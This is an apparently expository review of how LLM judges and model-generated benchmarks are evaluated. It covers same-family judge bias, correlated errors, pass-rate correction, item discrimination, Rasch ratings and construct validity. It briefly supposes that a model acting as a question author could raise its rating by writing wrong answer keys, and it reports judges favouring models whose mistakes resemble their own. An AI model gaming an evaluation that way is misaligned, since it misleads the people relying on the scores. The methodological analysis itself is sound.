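CoEval can bar judges from grading their own company's models, but its domain studies didn't always do so. GPT-4o mini was both a judge and a candidate in tests of drug interactions, clinical reasoning and legal analysis. Apartsin and Aperstein estimated its favouritism towards OpenAI's models at +0.04, −0.04 and −0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, which suggests no consistent bias. Dropping same-company judges changed no score by more than 0.016 and left the three candidates in the same order.

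CoEval doesn't report this check for a larger study, in which six models answered 100 questions in four domains. Three judges produced 1,800 scores, which is 6 × 100 × 3, so every judge must have graded every candidate, including those from its own company. The judges were versions of GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku, and candidates with those names won all four domains. They were probably the strongest of the six, but it would have been easy to recalculate the rankings without the same-company scores.

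CoEval's rule also applies only to judges. A generator can still write questions that it or a related model will answer, although the Silencer and RankJudge experiments found that generators can gain an advantage this way.

Most of the models are also old or small for a 2026 study. Results from GPT-3.5 Turbo and SmolLM2 are a poor guide to how a panel of current models would behave.

### When wrong judges outnumber right ones

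Weighting each judge by its agreement with the others limits the harm a few broken judges can do. Apartsin and Aperstein added three broken judges to a panel of four: one gave random scores, one always gave the same score and one gave high scores to bad answers. The plain mean's correlation with the reference measures fell from 0.238 to 0.126, but the weighted mean's correlation was still 0.228. Even six random judges didn't outweigh the four good ones, because random scores don't agree with one another.

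The method failed when the bad judges shared an error. Once a panel had five of them and four good judges, the five formed the apparent consensus, so the method gave them all the weight and reversed the ranking.

Apartsin and Aperstein argue that using judges from different companies protects against this, because such judges are unlikely to share a bias. Their experiments don't test that assumption, but other researchers have tested it.

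### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

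In a regression on the first set, being from the same company raised two models' agreement rate by only 2.2 percentage points, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5 points. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the accuracy effect, because accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer when the key marks it wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models called CAPA. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, except that the agreement expected by chance is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. If two models each get 60% of four-option questions right, then by chance they would both be right 36% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 5% of the time, for a total of 41%.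 If they agree on 65% of questions, CAPA is (0.65 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.4. The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option instead of just their final choices. By this measure too, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

These studies looked at models answering questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

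*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *φ* is the mean correlation between the judges' errors, which was 0.391. The result is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

Kohli's formula has the same denominator as Spearman–Brown, but it uses the correlation between the judges' errors rather than between their scores. A high correlation therefore means that the judges are wrong together, whereas in Spearman–Brown it counts as a sign that they are measuring the same thing. CoEval can't distinguish the two cases because it has no correct answers to compare the scores with.

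Kohli ran the same comparison on four sets of 1,000 items. RewardBench, the last row, asks which of two answers is better.

| Task | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
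| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even when all nine judges agreed on an item in the first set, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's worth to 1.93 votes. Weighting the judges by their accuracy barely helped.

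Some of the correlation probably comes from ambiguous sentences rather than shared training. When Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human labels, the panels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. But the nine models were worth only 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where the answers are clearer.

The nine judges' average accuracy on the first set was 67.5%, so the panel still beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points. Finding the best judge takes labelled examples, so an evaluator without any is usually better off with the panel.

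Newer models show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over a fixed set of grades. On Jev's most confident errors across seven sets of graded work, such as essays and chatbot replies, the three language models repeated its wrong grade 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Taking the median grade from several judges was never significantly more accurate than using the best single judge.

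"Wrong" here means different from the human grade, and the human graders often disagreed with each other. Where several people had graded the same work, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on grades they disagreed about. The human graders may also have followed conventions that the written rubric didn't mention. If so, models that followed the rubric would all make the same "mistake".

So the company name is a weak guide to whether two judges err independently. An evaluator with some labelled examples can measure how often judges make the same mistakes and choose ones that tend to be wrong on different examples.

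Researchers can check a panel without human labels by having it grade answers of known quality. *GPBam* (2026) does this for essays on German public law. Judges from three developers grade each essay, and the median becomes its score. They also grade three controls for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. The median limits the effect of one unusual judge but not of an error all three share. The controls can reveal a shared error, such as a high score for the solution to a different case.

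### Grading questions the judge can't answer

Without an answer key, a judge has to rely partly on its own answer to the question. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and passes every answer that matches its own. Suppose also that when it and a solver are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

- A weaker solver gets 60 questions right, all among the 80 that the judge knows. Both are wrong on 20 questions and agree on 12 of them, so the solver scores 72.
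- A stronger solver gets 90 right, including all 80 that the judge knows. Both are wrong on ten and agree on six, so the solver scores 86.

The true gap of 30 points shrinks to 14 in the judge's scores, because the weaker solver gets credit for errors it shares with the judge and the stronger one loses credit for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used the judge models' own answers as the answer key. Judges inflated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to the judge, and underrated stronger ones. Real judges could be more accurate, because a model may recognise a correct answer that it couldn't have produced.

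Goel and colleagues found the same problem when they tested real judges without an answer key. Nine judges graded free-text answers from 39 models and gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy (the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama 3.1 70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

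Judges without a reference answer also tend to be lenient. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) studied this in three languages. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed between runs.

A correct reference answer makes the judge's job easier, because it only has to compare two texts. This works well when a question has one right answer, but it can do harm when many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found this with news summaries. The paper measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. A judge scored 0.565 when it saw only the summary and 0.552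 when it also saw a correct reference summary. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding the reference as well removed 82% of that gain. A good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge may then treat them as errors.

For this kind of task, giving a judge the source document helps more than giving it a model answer. On another collection of texts with labelled errors, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it scored lower than the cheapest did with it.

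CoEval's generator writes reference answers from memory, so they can be wrong too, and a judge that follows them will repeat the errors.

### Correcting a pass rate

If people grade a sample of the answers, an evaluator can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the overall score. The calculation needs two rates: *q*₁, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *q*₀, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the solver's true accuracy is *θ*, the judge will on average pass

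*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

Suppose the solver gets 60% of questions right, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. It passes 0.95 × 60% = 57% of all answers correctly and 0.20 × 40% = 8% by mistake. The observed score is 65%. Solving for *θ* recovers the truth:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) = (0.65 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.45/0.75 = 0.60

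The same judge would give a solver with 90% accuracy a score of 87.5%. It overrates weak solvers and underrates strong ones, so a 30-point gap in accuracy between two solvers becomes a 22.5-point gap in their scores.

This can be applied to the human check in *Beyond Case Law*, where, by the paper's counts, the judge accepted 85% of right answers and rejected about 97% of wrong ones. If the judge passed half of another solver's answers and made errors at the same rates, that solver's true accuracy would be about 57%.

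High overall agreement with people doesn't guarantee that the correction will work. A judge that accepts every answer agrees with people 90% of the time if 90% of the answers are right, but it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the correction depends on the gap between how often a judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. For this judge the gap is zero, so the formula divides by zero.

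The correction can also save surprisingly little human work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the variance of the corrected score:

Var(*θ*) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁]/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here the judge grades *n* test answers, and people check *m*₁ right and *m*₀ wrong answers to measure its error rates. In the 60% example, with 1,000 test answers and 100 checks of each kind, the margin of error is about 6.7 percentage points. If people had graded 200 random test answers instead, it would have been about 6.8 points. With unlimited test answers, the margin using the judge would fall to 5.4 points.

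Lee and colleagues also worked out when a judge is worth using. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be more than about 85% accurate to beat human grading with the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested met the general version of this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, which also compares answers. Testing the newest models has a further limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the solver, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

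*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected score can be unstable when there are few human labels. The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the test as in the human-checked sample. The share of right answers can differ between the two without causing bias, but the wrong answers have to be about equally hard to spot in both.

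That assumption often fails when one judge grades several solvers. Suppose the judge above accepts 40% of wrong answers from its own model family instead of 20%. A solver from that family with a true accuracy of 60% would then score 73%, and correcting with the general error rates would only lower this to 71%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the error rates separately for each pair of judge and solver, which multiplies the human work by the number of solvers.

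## BenchBench and telling hard questions from broken ones

When most solvers fail a question, it may be very hard, or its answer key may be wrong. The average score looks the same in both cases, so it helps to check which solvers answered correctly. The question is probably hard if only the best solver gets it right, and probably broken if the best solvers miss it and a weak one gets it right.

BenchBench, from March 2026, uses this kind of evidence to score models as writers of tests. It works in three stages:

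1. The system summarises an existing test as a "domain card", which lists the topics, typical terms, and any requirements for language or images.
2. Six models each write about 300 new questions from the card. Quotas fix the mix of topics, formats, five difficulty levels and "adversarial" questions, which target likely mistakes.
3. A panel of ten solvers answers the questions. Programs grade what they can and a model judge grades the rest. The system drops questions that break the format rules or that a separate quality judge finds ambiguous or wrongly keyed.

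The existing tests cover computer science, maths, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Chinese and image-based versions bring the number of new tests to nine. The English computer science test adds Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as both generators and solvers. The generators also see excerpts from the original questions, so the new questions may resemble them more closely than if the generators saw only a summary.

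The results form a table with a row for each solver and a column for each generator. The entry for solver *a* and generator *g* is

*M*(*a*, *g*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *z*(*a*, *i*)

where *z*(*a*, *i*) is the solver's score on item *i*, from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of *g*'s surviving items on which *a* has a score. The family gap, a solver's advantage on tests from its own provider, comes from the same table:

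Δ(*a*) = mean of *M*(*a*, *g*) over generators in *a*'s family − mean of *M*(*a*, *g*) over all other generators

### Difficulty and discrimination

Item difficulty is the share of solvers who answer correctly, so a higher number means an easier item. Discrimination is the correlation between solvers' results on an item and their total scores on the other items. Including the item in the total would inflate the correlation.

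Suppose five solvers, from A (strongest) to E (weakest), answer three items. The answer key for item 3 is wrong. A, B and C answer that item correctly, and D makes the same mistake as the generator.

| Solver | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3, wrong key | Item 3, corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
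| Difficulty | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.56 | 0.91 |

The solvers' totals on the other two items are 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1. With the wrong key, the mean score on item 3 is 0.2. Multiplying each solver's two deviations from these means and adding the products gives −1. The squared deviations add up to 4 for the totals and 0.8 for item 3, so the correlation is −1/√(4 × 0.8), or about −0.56.

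Item 3 looks like the hardest question on the test if you consider only difficulty. A sound question that only A could answer would also have a difficulty of 0.2, but its discrimination would be +0.56.

The wrong key for item 3 also lowers the discrimination of the other items, because item 3 is part of their totals. When the key is corrected, item 1's discrimination rises from 0.17 to 0.91 and item 2's from 0.41 to 0.67. In a long test, one wrong key has little effect on the other items, but many wrong keys could make one another harder to detect.

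*Ask-E* (2026) counts a question's author as successful if the models being tested differ in their ability to solve it. If an evaluator checked only whether the models' marks differ, item 3, which has a wrong answer key, would count as a success. The evaluator also needs to check which models scored higher.

### What a negative value can and can't show

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove that if a single ability explains all the results, every sound item should correlate positively with the total score. They used a related statistic, an item's average correlation with the other items, to pick 50 suspicious items from each of nine existing benchmarks. Reviewers confirmed serious flaws in up to 84% of the items picked from a benchmark.

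Some of the flaws were in the grading. On one GSM8K question, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 had a flaw, and 93% of those flaws were in the grading. Correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

A sound item can also have negative discrimination if it tests a different ability from the rest of the test, like a poetry question in a maths exam. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) counts this mismatch as a fault, along with wrong keys, bad grading and ambiguity. Its statistic, like discrimination, can flag an item but can't identify which fault it has, so someone still has to read it.

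The opposite error is more worrying for generated tests. If the strongest solvers share the generator's mistake, their answers will match the wrong key, and the item will have positive discrimination.

Small panels are unreliable too. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, but BenchBench normally uses ten models from six families. By a rough calculation, an item with a true discrimination of 0.3 would show negative discrimination about one time in five with a random panel of ten models. Many of the BenchBench items with negative discrimination could therefore be sound.

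### Which questions BenchBench rejected

The generators wrote 16,669 items and the system kept 14,893, so it rejected 10.7%. These are the results for the six generators that wrote all nine tests:

| Generator | Rejected | Mean discrimination | Items with negative discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% |
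| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% |

The rejection rate and mean discrimination have a correlation of −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their questions are invalid or ambiguous. That is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. With only these six pairs of numbers, unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least this far from zero nearly one time in five. Without GPT-5 mini, the correlation shrinks to about −0.15. On the English computer science test, which had eight generators, the published figures give about 0.04.

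The published rejection rates also don't fully match the item counts. The English computer science test lost 339 of its 2,390 items, or 14.2%, but no generator's reported rate on that test is above 10.4%. The overall table of generators accounts for only 5,137 kept items, about a third of the total, so it may not cover all nine tests.

The breakdown by the generator's own difficulty label is more informative:

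| Declared difficulty | Items written | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple recall) | 2,272 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 4,072 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 5,350 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 3,421 | 16.0% |
| 5 (long reasoning) | 1,554 | 19.9% |

The system also rejected 18.5% of adversarial questions, compared with 8.1% of standard ones. Generators may well make more mistakes when writing harder questions. The quality judge may also misclassify hard questions as broken. It receives the answer key alongside a sample of the solvers' answers, labelled with the solvers' names, so a correct key can look wrong if several well-known models miss a hard question.

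Question format could also explain part of the pattern. The system rejected 24.0% of questions that required a structured answer, such as a table, compared with 6.0% of those with a single correct option. Experts could estimate how many of the rejected level-5 questions were sound by reviewing a sample without seeing the solvers' answers.

A large fall in scores is equally ambiguous, because hard questions and wrong answer keys can both lower strong solvers' scores. On the Chinese test of reasoning about beliefs, strong solvers scored 62.1 points lower on Qwen's adversarial questions than on its standard ones. Zheng and colleagues cite this as effective adversarial design, though they warn elsewhere that such a drop means little unless the questions are valid and discriminate well. Qwen's questions most need that check, because Qwen had the highest overall rates of both rejected items and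 negative discrimination.

### The human audit

Two people independently rated a sample of 150 items, 25 from each generator, and both gave complete ratings for 146. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of those, or 3.4%. The raters agreed on 97.3% of the items, mostly because they both passed nearly all of them. These counts mean that both raters flagged one item and only one rater flagged each of the other four. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance much as kappa does, was 0.32.

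They also rated each answer key's correctness from 1 to 5, but their agreement was about what chance would produce (alpha = 0.02). We therefore can't use the audit to estimate how often the keys are wrong. The audit does suggest that obviously unusable questions are uncommon, although with a random sample of this size, the true rate could be between about 1.5% and 8%.

The audit doesn't validate the automatic filter either. Across generators, the rate of fatal flaws correlated with the rejection rate at 0.46, but the 95% interval runs from −0.57 to 1.00. Zheng and colleagues compare only these overall rates. Checking whether the raters and the filter flagged the same items would be a much better use of the same ratings.

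### Overlapping roles and family gaps

BenchBench separates the jobs less strictly than DeclineCraft does. Every generator writes its own answer keys and is also a solver. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the 22% of responses that programs can't, and two models from the same family have other jobs. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes and answers questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answers them.

The grading prompt doesn't name the solver, but the judge could still favour Gemini's style. If it scored Gemini's answers five points too high on 22% of responses, Gemini's overall scores would rise by 1.1 points. That increase is small, but most of the family gaps are small too. Zheng and colleagues could test for this by recalculating the table from program-graded responses alone. The discrimination figures already exclude the responses that Gemini graded.

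Unlike Silencer's measure of self-bias, the family gap doesn't adjust for some tests being easier than others. The last column below roughly corrects for this on the English computer science test. It subtracts from the gap the difference between the whole panel's accuracy on each family's questions and the panel's average accuracy on the other generators' questions.

| Family | Published gap, in points | Gap after the correction |
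|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −6.1 |

Seven of the eight corrected gaps are within 1.2 points of zero, and sampling error alone could be 2 to 5 points. The gaps show no sign of a general family advantage, though an advantage of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. Claude did worse on its own questions than their difficulty explains, and the published figures don't show why.

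The Token Games, in which programs check the answers to puzzles written by models, gives a similar result. Henniger and Poesia found that a model was no more likely to solve a puzzle written by a model from its own developer than one written by another developer's model, with an odds ratio of 1.03 (1 means no difference).

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether each generated test ranked the solvers in the expected order, and found that agreement varied sharply between subjects. They allow the expected order to come from either the original test or the combined results of the generated tests. Agreement with the combined results would show only that the generated tests are consistent with one another, which they could be even if they shared the same errors.

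### Estimating ability and difficulty together

MathDuels, in which 19 models write problems for one another, can't compare solvers fairly by their plain averages. No model has to solve its own problems, so the author of the hardest problems gets an easier test than everyone else. Xu and colleagues correct for this with the Rasch model, which has long been used for human exams. It gives the probability that solver *m* solves problem *p* as

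*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(*s*ₘ − *d*ₚ))

Here *s*ₘ is the solver's ability and *d*ₚ is the problem's difficulty. If the two are equal, the solver has a 50% chance of solving the problem. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73%.

A program finds the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely. It applies a small penalty to extreme difficulties, because a problem that no model solves would otherwise have infinite difficulty. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems, converted to a chess-style scale.

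This solves the problem of unequal tests but doesn't identify broken questions. The Rasch model assumes that all questions discriminate equally well, so a question's estimated difficulty depends mainly on how many solvers succeed, not on which ones. In a long test, a question that only A can solve would have nearly the same estimated difficulty as one that only D "solves" because the answer key is wrong. An author could therefore raise its rating by writing wrong answer keys.

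MathDuels relies on its verifier to prevent this. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a sound problem about an operator on functions but supplied the wrong answer. Fifteen of 17 solvers answered 1/π, and the verifier changed the answer key to match. When an author's key is wrong, MathDuels also caps the difficulty it counts for that problem at the average difficulty of the problems the author keyed correctly.

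The verifier checks only problems that a solver missed, so it never examines a wrong key that matches every solver's answer. It also can't supply the right answer if every answer is wrong. In the repeat check with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two verifiers chose the same answer on 99.4% of the problems that both kept. Xu and colleagues checked the two disagreements by hand and found that each verifier had been wrong once.

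### Is writing tests a separate skill?

Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.37 between how well models answer questions and how well they write them. Their index of writing quality rewards questions that separate stronger models from weaker ones, and penalises rejected questions and those that weaker models tend to answer better. They conclude that writing tests is a distinct ability. But the correlation appears to come from only six models, and about a quarter of random orderings of six models would give one at least as high.

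Larger comparisons show a closer relationship. The published MathDuels ratings give a rank correlation of 0.59 between solving and writing across 19 models, and Henniger and Poesia report 0.81 across 18. Both groups include low-effort versions of some models, and the second includes the much older GPT-4o. Including these models widens the range of ability, which tends to raise the correlation. The studies also score writing differently, since a duel rewards an author for defeating its opponents, while BenchBench's index rewards questions that rank solvers consistently.

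Even so, there are clear exceptions. In MathDuels, Grok 4.20 ranked seventh as a solver and last as an author. One of its problems required only a standard formula, and every solver got it right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best author, although GPT-5.4 was the better solver. On average, solvers succeeded on 62.9% of Gemini's problems. It makes sense to measure the two skills separately, even though they are related.

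Henniger and Poesia go further and conclude that creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them, because puzzle authors failed to win 83.7% of rounds. This doesn't establish their claim, because an author wins only when its opponent fails. Strong solvers therefore make writing look harder than it would if the same authors faced weaker ones.

An unrelated project from May 2026 is also called BenchBench. In Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench*, models write whole benchmarks for one another and revise them after seeing what failed. GPT-5.2 was the only model to produce one that was both solvable and hard for the others. The task in its benchmark was to work out the reimbursable total from a packet of travel expenses with voided and duplicate receipts. The other models tended to write tasks that were too easy or impossible to solve. GPT-5.4 was best at solving the others'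 benchmarks but didn't write a successful one itself. The project is small and at an early stage, so it adds only a little evidence that the best solver isn't always the best author.

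## AutoSciBench, YourBench and whether generated tests measure the named capability

A test can have correct answer keys and separate strong models from weak ones, and still not measure the capability it is named after. For example, a maths test made of long word problems also measures reading. If the models differ more in reading than in maths, the ranking will mostly reflect reading. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is meant to measure. It needs extra attention in generated tests, because a model can write hundreds of plausible questions without anyone deciding what the capability includes.

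### Four kinds of evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Keyword searches and a model narrowed 46,114 papers to 522, and 29 experts screened and assessed the rest. The review uses types of validity that come from psychological testing. Four of them are especially useful for a generated test, here one of chemistry:

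| Evidence | Usual name | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the subject | Content validity | The questions include every main area of chemistry in sensible proportions |
| Agreement with trusted tests | Convergent validity | Models that do well on established chemistry tests do well on this one |
| Independence from unrelated skills | Discriminant validity | Scores follow chemistry results more closely than history or reading results |
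| Prediction of real performance | Predictive validity | Models with high scores make fewer mistakes when chemists use them at work |

Many benchmarks offer little of this evidence. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that test similar skills, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These percentages are approximate because when two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52.

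Language models wrote at least some of the questions in 31.2% of the benchmarks. A generator that imitates an existing test can copy its gaps. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a US maths competition whose writers choose numbers that are easy to handle by hand because calculators are banned. A test built from AIME problems, or from generated imitations of them, wouldn't show how well a model handles large numbers.

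### MMLU rebuilt from documents

YourBench, a system that writes questions from documents, offers evidence of agreement with a trusted test. Its developers rebuilt seven MMLU subjects from source documents and gave both versions to eight models from 2023 and 2024. These are the averages of the seven subject scores:

| Solver | Original MMLU | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
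| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The order is identical, so the Spearman correlation is 1. This is partly luck, because about half a point separates second place from fourth on the rebuilt version, and each average has a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

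The subject scores show that the two versions are quite different tests. The models' average fell from 83% to 48% in social science but rose from 51% to 58% in virology. The model that did best on the rebuilt social science questions got 52% of them right, compared with 91% of the originals. The new questions may ask about more obscure details, or many of their answer keys may be wrong.

Across all the models tested as generators in YourBench, human annotators judged about 85% of the questions valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the passage. But a question about a trivial detail in a social science article could meet all three conditions without testing much social science.

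The developers also calculated a correlation of only 0.38 over all 56 combinations of model and subject, mostly because the difficulty of the subjects changed. Within social science, the rank correlation between the two versions is 0.88.

The choice of generator also affects coverage. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the highest share of valid questions but the least varied set. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied set, with 81% valid, and DeepSeek V3 did well on both measures. Even a varied test can leave out topics. When a generator works from a document collection, as it also does in Majurski and Matuszek's method, the test will omit any topic the documents don't cover.

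### Agreement with human votes

Researchers can also compare a generated test with human judgments. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 prompts for each task and grade the answers from 1 to 6. For chat, they compared the resulting model rankings with those from Chatbot Arena's human votes. They also ranked the models by average score or average rank across standard benchmarks.

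The table shows how many pairs of models each method ranked in the same order as the human votes did. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Pairs | Generated test | Standard benchmarks, average score | Standard benchmarks, average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 231 | 198 | 191 | 205 |
| Chinese | 231 | 193 | 191 | 197 |
| French | 66 | 56 | 50 | 48 |
| Korean | 78 | 66 | 62 | 64 |
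| Images, in English | 66 | 56 | 54 | 54 |

This is good agreement for a test that cost about $5 in English. But Pombal and colleagues go too far in concluding that it outperforms standard benchmarks. Averaging ranks did better in English and Chinese, and the lead on images is two pairs, which could come from one model moving two places.

Agreement with Arena votes shows that a test favors something close to what voters like, which can include tone and formatting as well as correctness. Pombal and colleagues point out that GPQA cost over $100,000 to make and agreed with the votes on only 73% of pairs. GPQA measures specialist science, so this doesn't make it a worse test. Almost perfect agreement between a science test and popular votes would be a reason to check whether the test measured science.

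Using different models to write and grade the test weakened the results only slightly. With Qwen2.5 72B as the generator and Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the English test put 191 pairs in order. Variety in the prompts mattered more than their number. Specifying more attributes, such as topic, difficulty and style, could raise agreement by over 6 percentage points, while increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 500 raised it by about 2.5.

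### Why tests of different skills can rank models alike

Suppose six models take a chemistry test and a history test:

| Model | Chemistry | History |
|---|---|---|
| P | 92 | 90 |
| Q | 90 | 89 |
| R | 88 | 92 |
| S | 60 | 62 |
| T | 45 | 42 |
| U | 30 | 35 |

The rank correlation between the history and chemistry tests is 0.83, although the two are unrelated, because large, well-trained models tend to be good at both subjects and small ones bad at both. Among the top three models, the correlation is −0.5. Someone choosing a model for chemistry would usually be choosing among those three, and the history test would rank the wrong one first.

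*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the simplest mathematical treatment of this problem, the latent factor model. It explains scores by abilities that nobody can observe directly. In a basic version, a chemistry score is general ability plus a chemistry-specific part, and a history score is the same general ability plus a history-specific part. If the parts are independent and the two specific parts vary equally, the correlation between the tests is

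*r* = Var(general)/(Var(general) + Var(specific))

If the standard deviation among the models is 20 points for general ability and 5 points for the specific parts, *r* is 400/425, or 0.94. On the same tests, the standard deviation of general ability might be only 3 points among models of similar strength, which would make *r* 9/34, or 0.26.

A high correlation with chemistry tests is therefore weak evidence unless the correlation with tests of other subjects is clearly lower. Recalculating the correlation for models of similar strength also helps. In YourBench's comparison, leaving out the two weakest models lowers the correlation between average scores only from 0.96 to 0.93, so those two models don't explain the agreement. But the remaining models differ in general ability, and a comparison with unrelated tests would show how much of the agreement comes from those differences.

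### How AutoSciBench builds science tasks

Coverage and agreement are harder to establish for tasks that take many steps. *AutoSciBench*, from October 2026, generates tasks in which an agent has to analyse scientific data files. It covers computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging, and builds each task as follows:

1. An agent studies human-made test questions and research papers, then proposes a concept: a scientific area, a type of data and the analysis to test.
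2. It writes a recipe that specifies the question, the data and how to compute the answer.
3. It finds or simulates the data, computes the answer key and writes the question.
4. A solver attempts the task three times without the key. A judge reads the attempts and decides whether the task has a clear, checkable answer and how hard it is. A task is "hard" if all three attempts fail.
5. If the task isn't both checkable and hard, the agent revises the recipe or the concept, for up to ten rounds in total.
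6. The agent records what made tasks too easy or unclear, and uses these notes when proposing later concepts.

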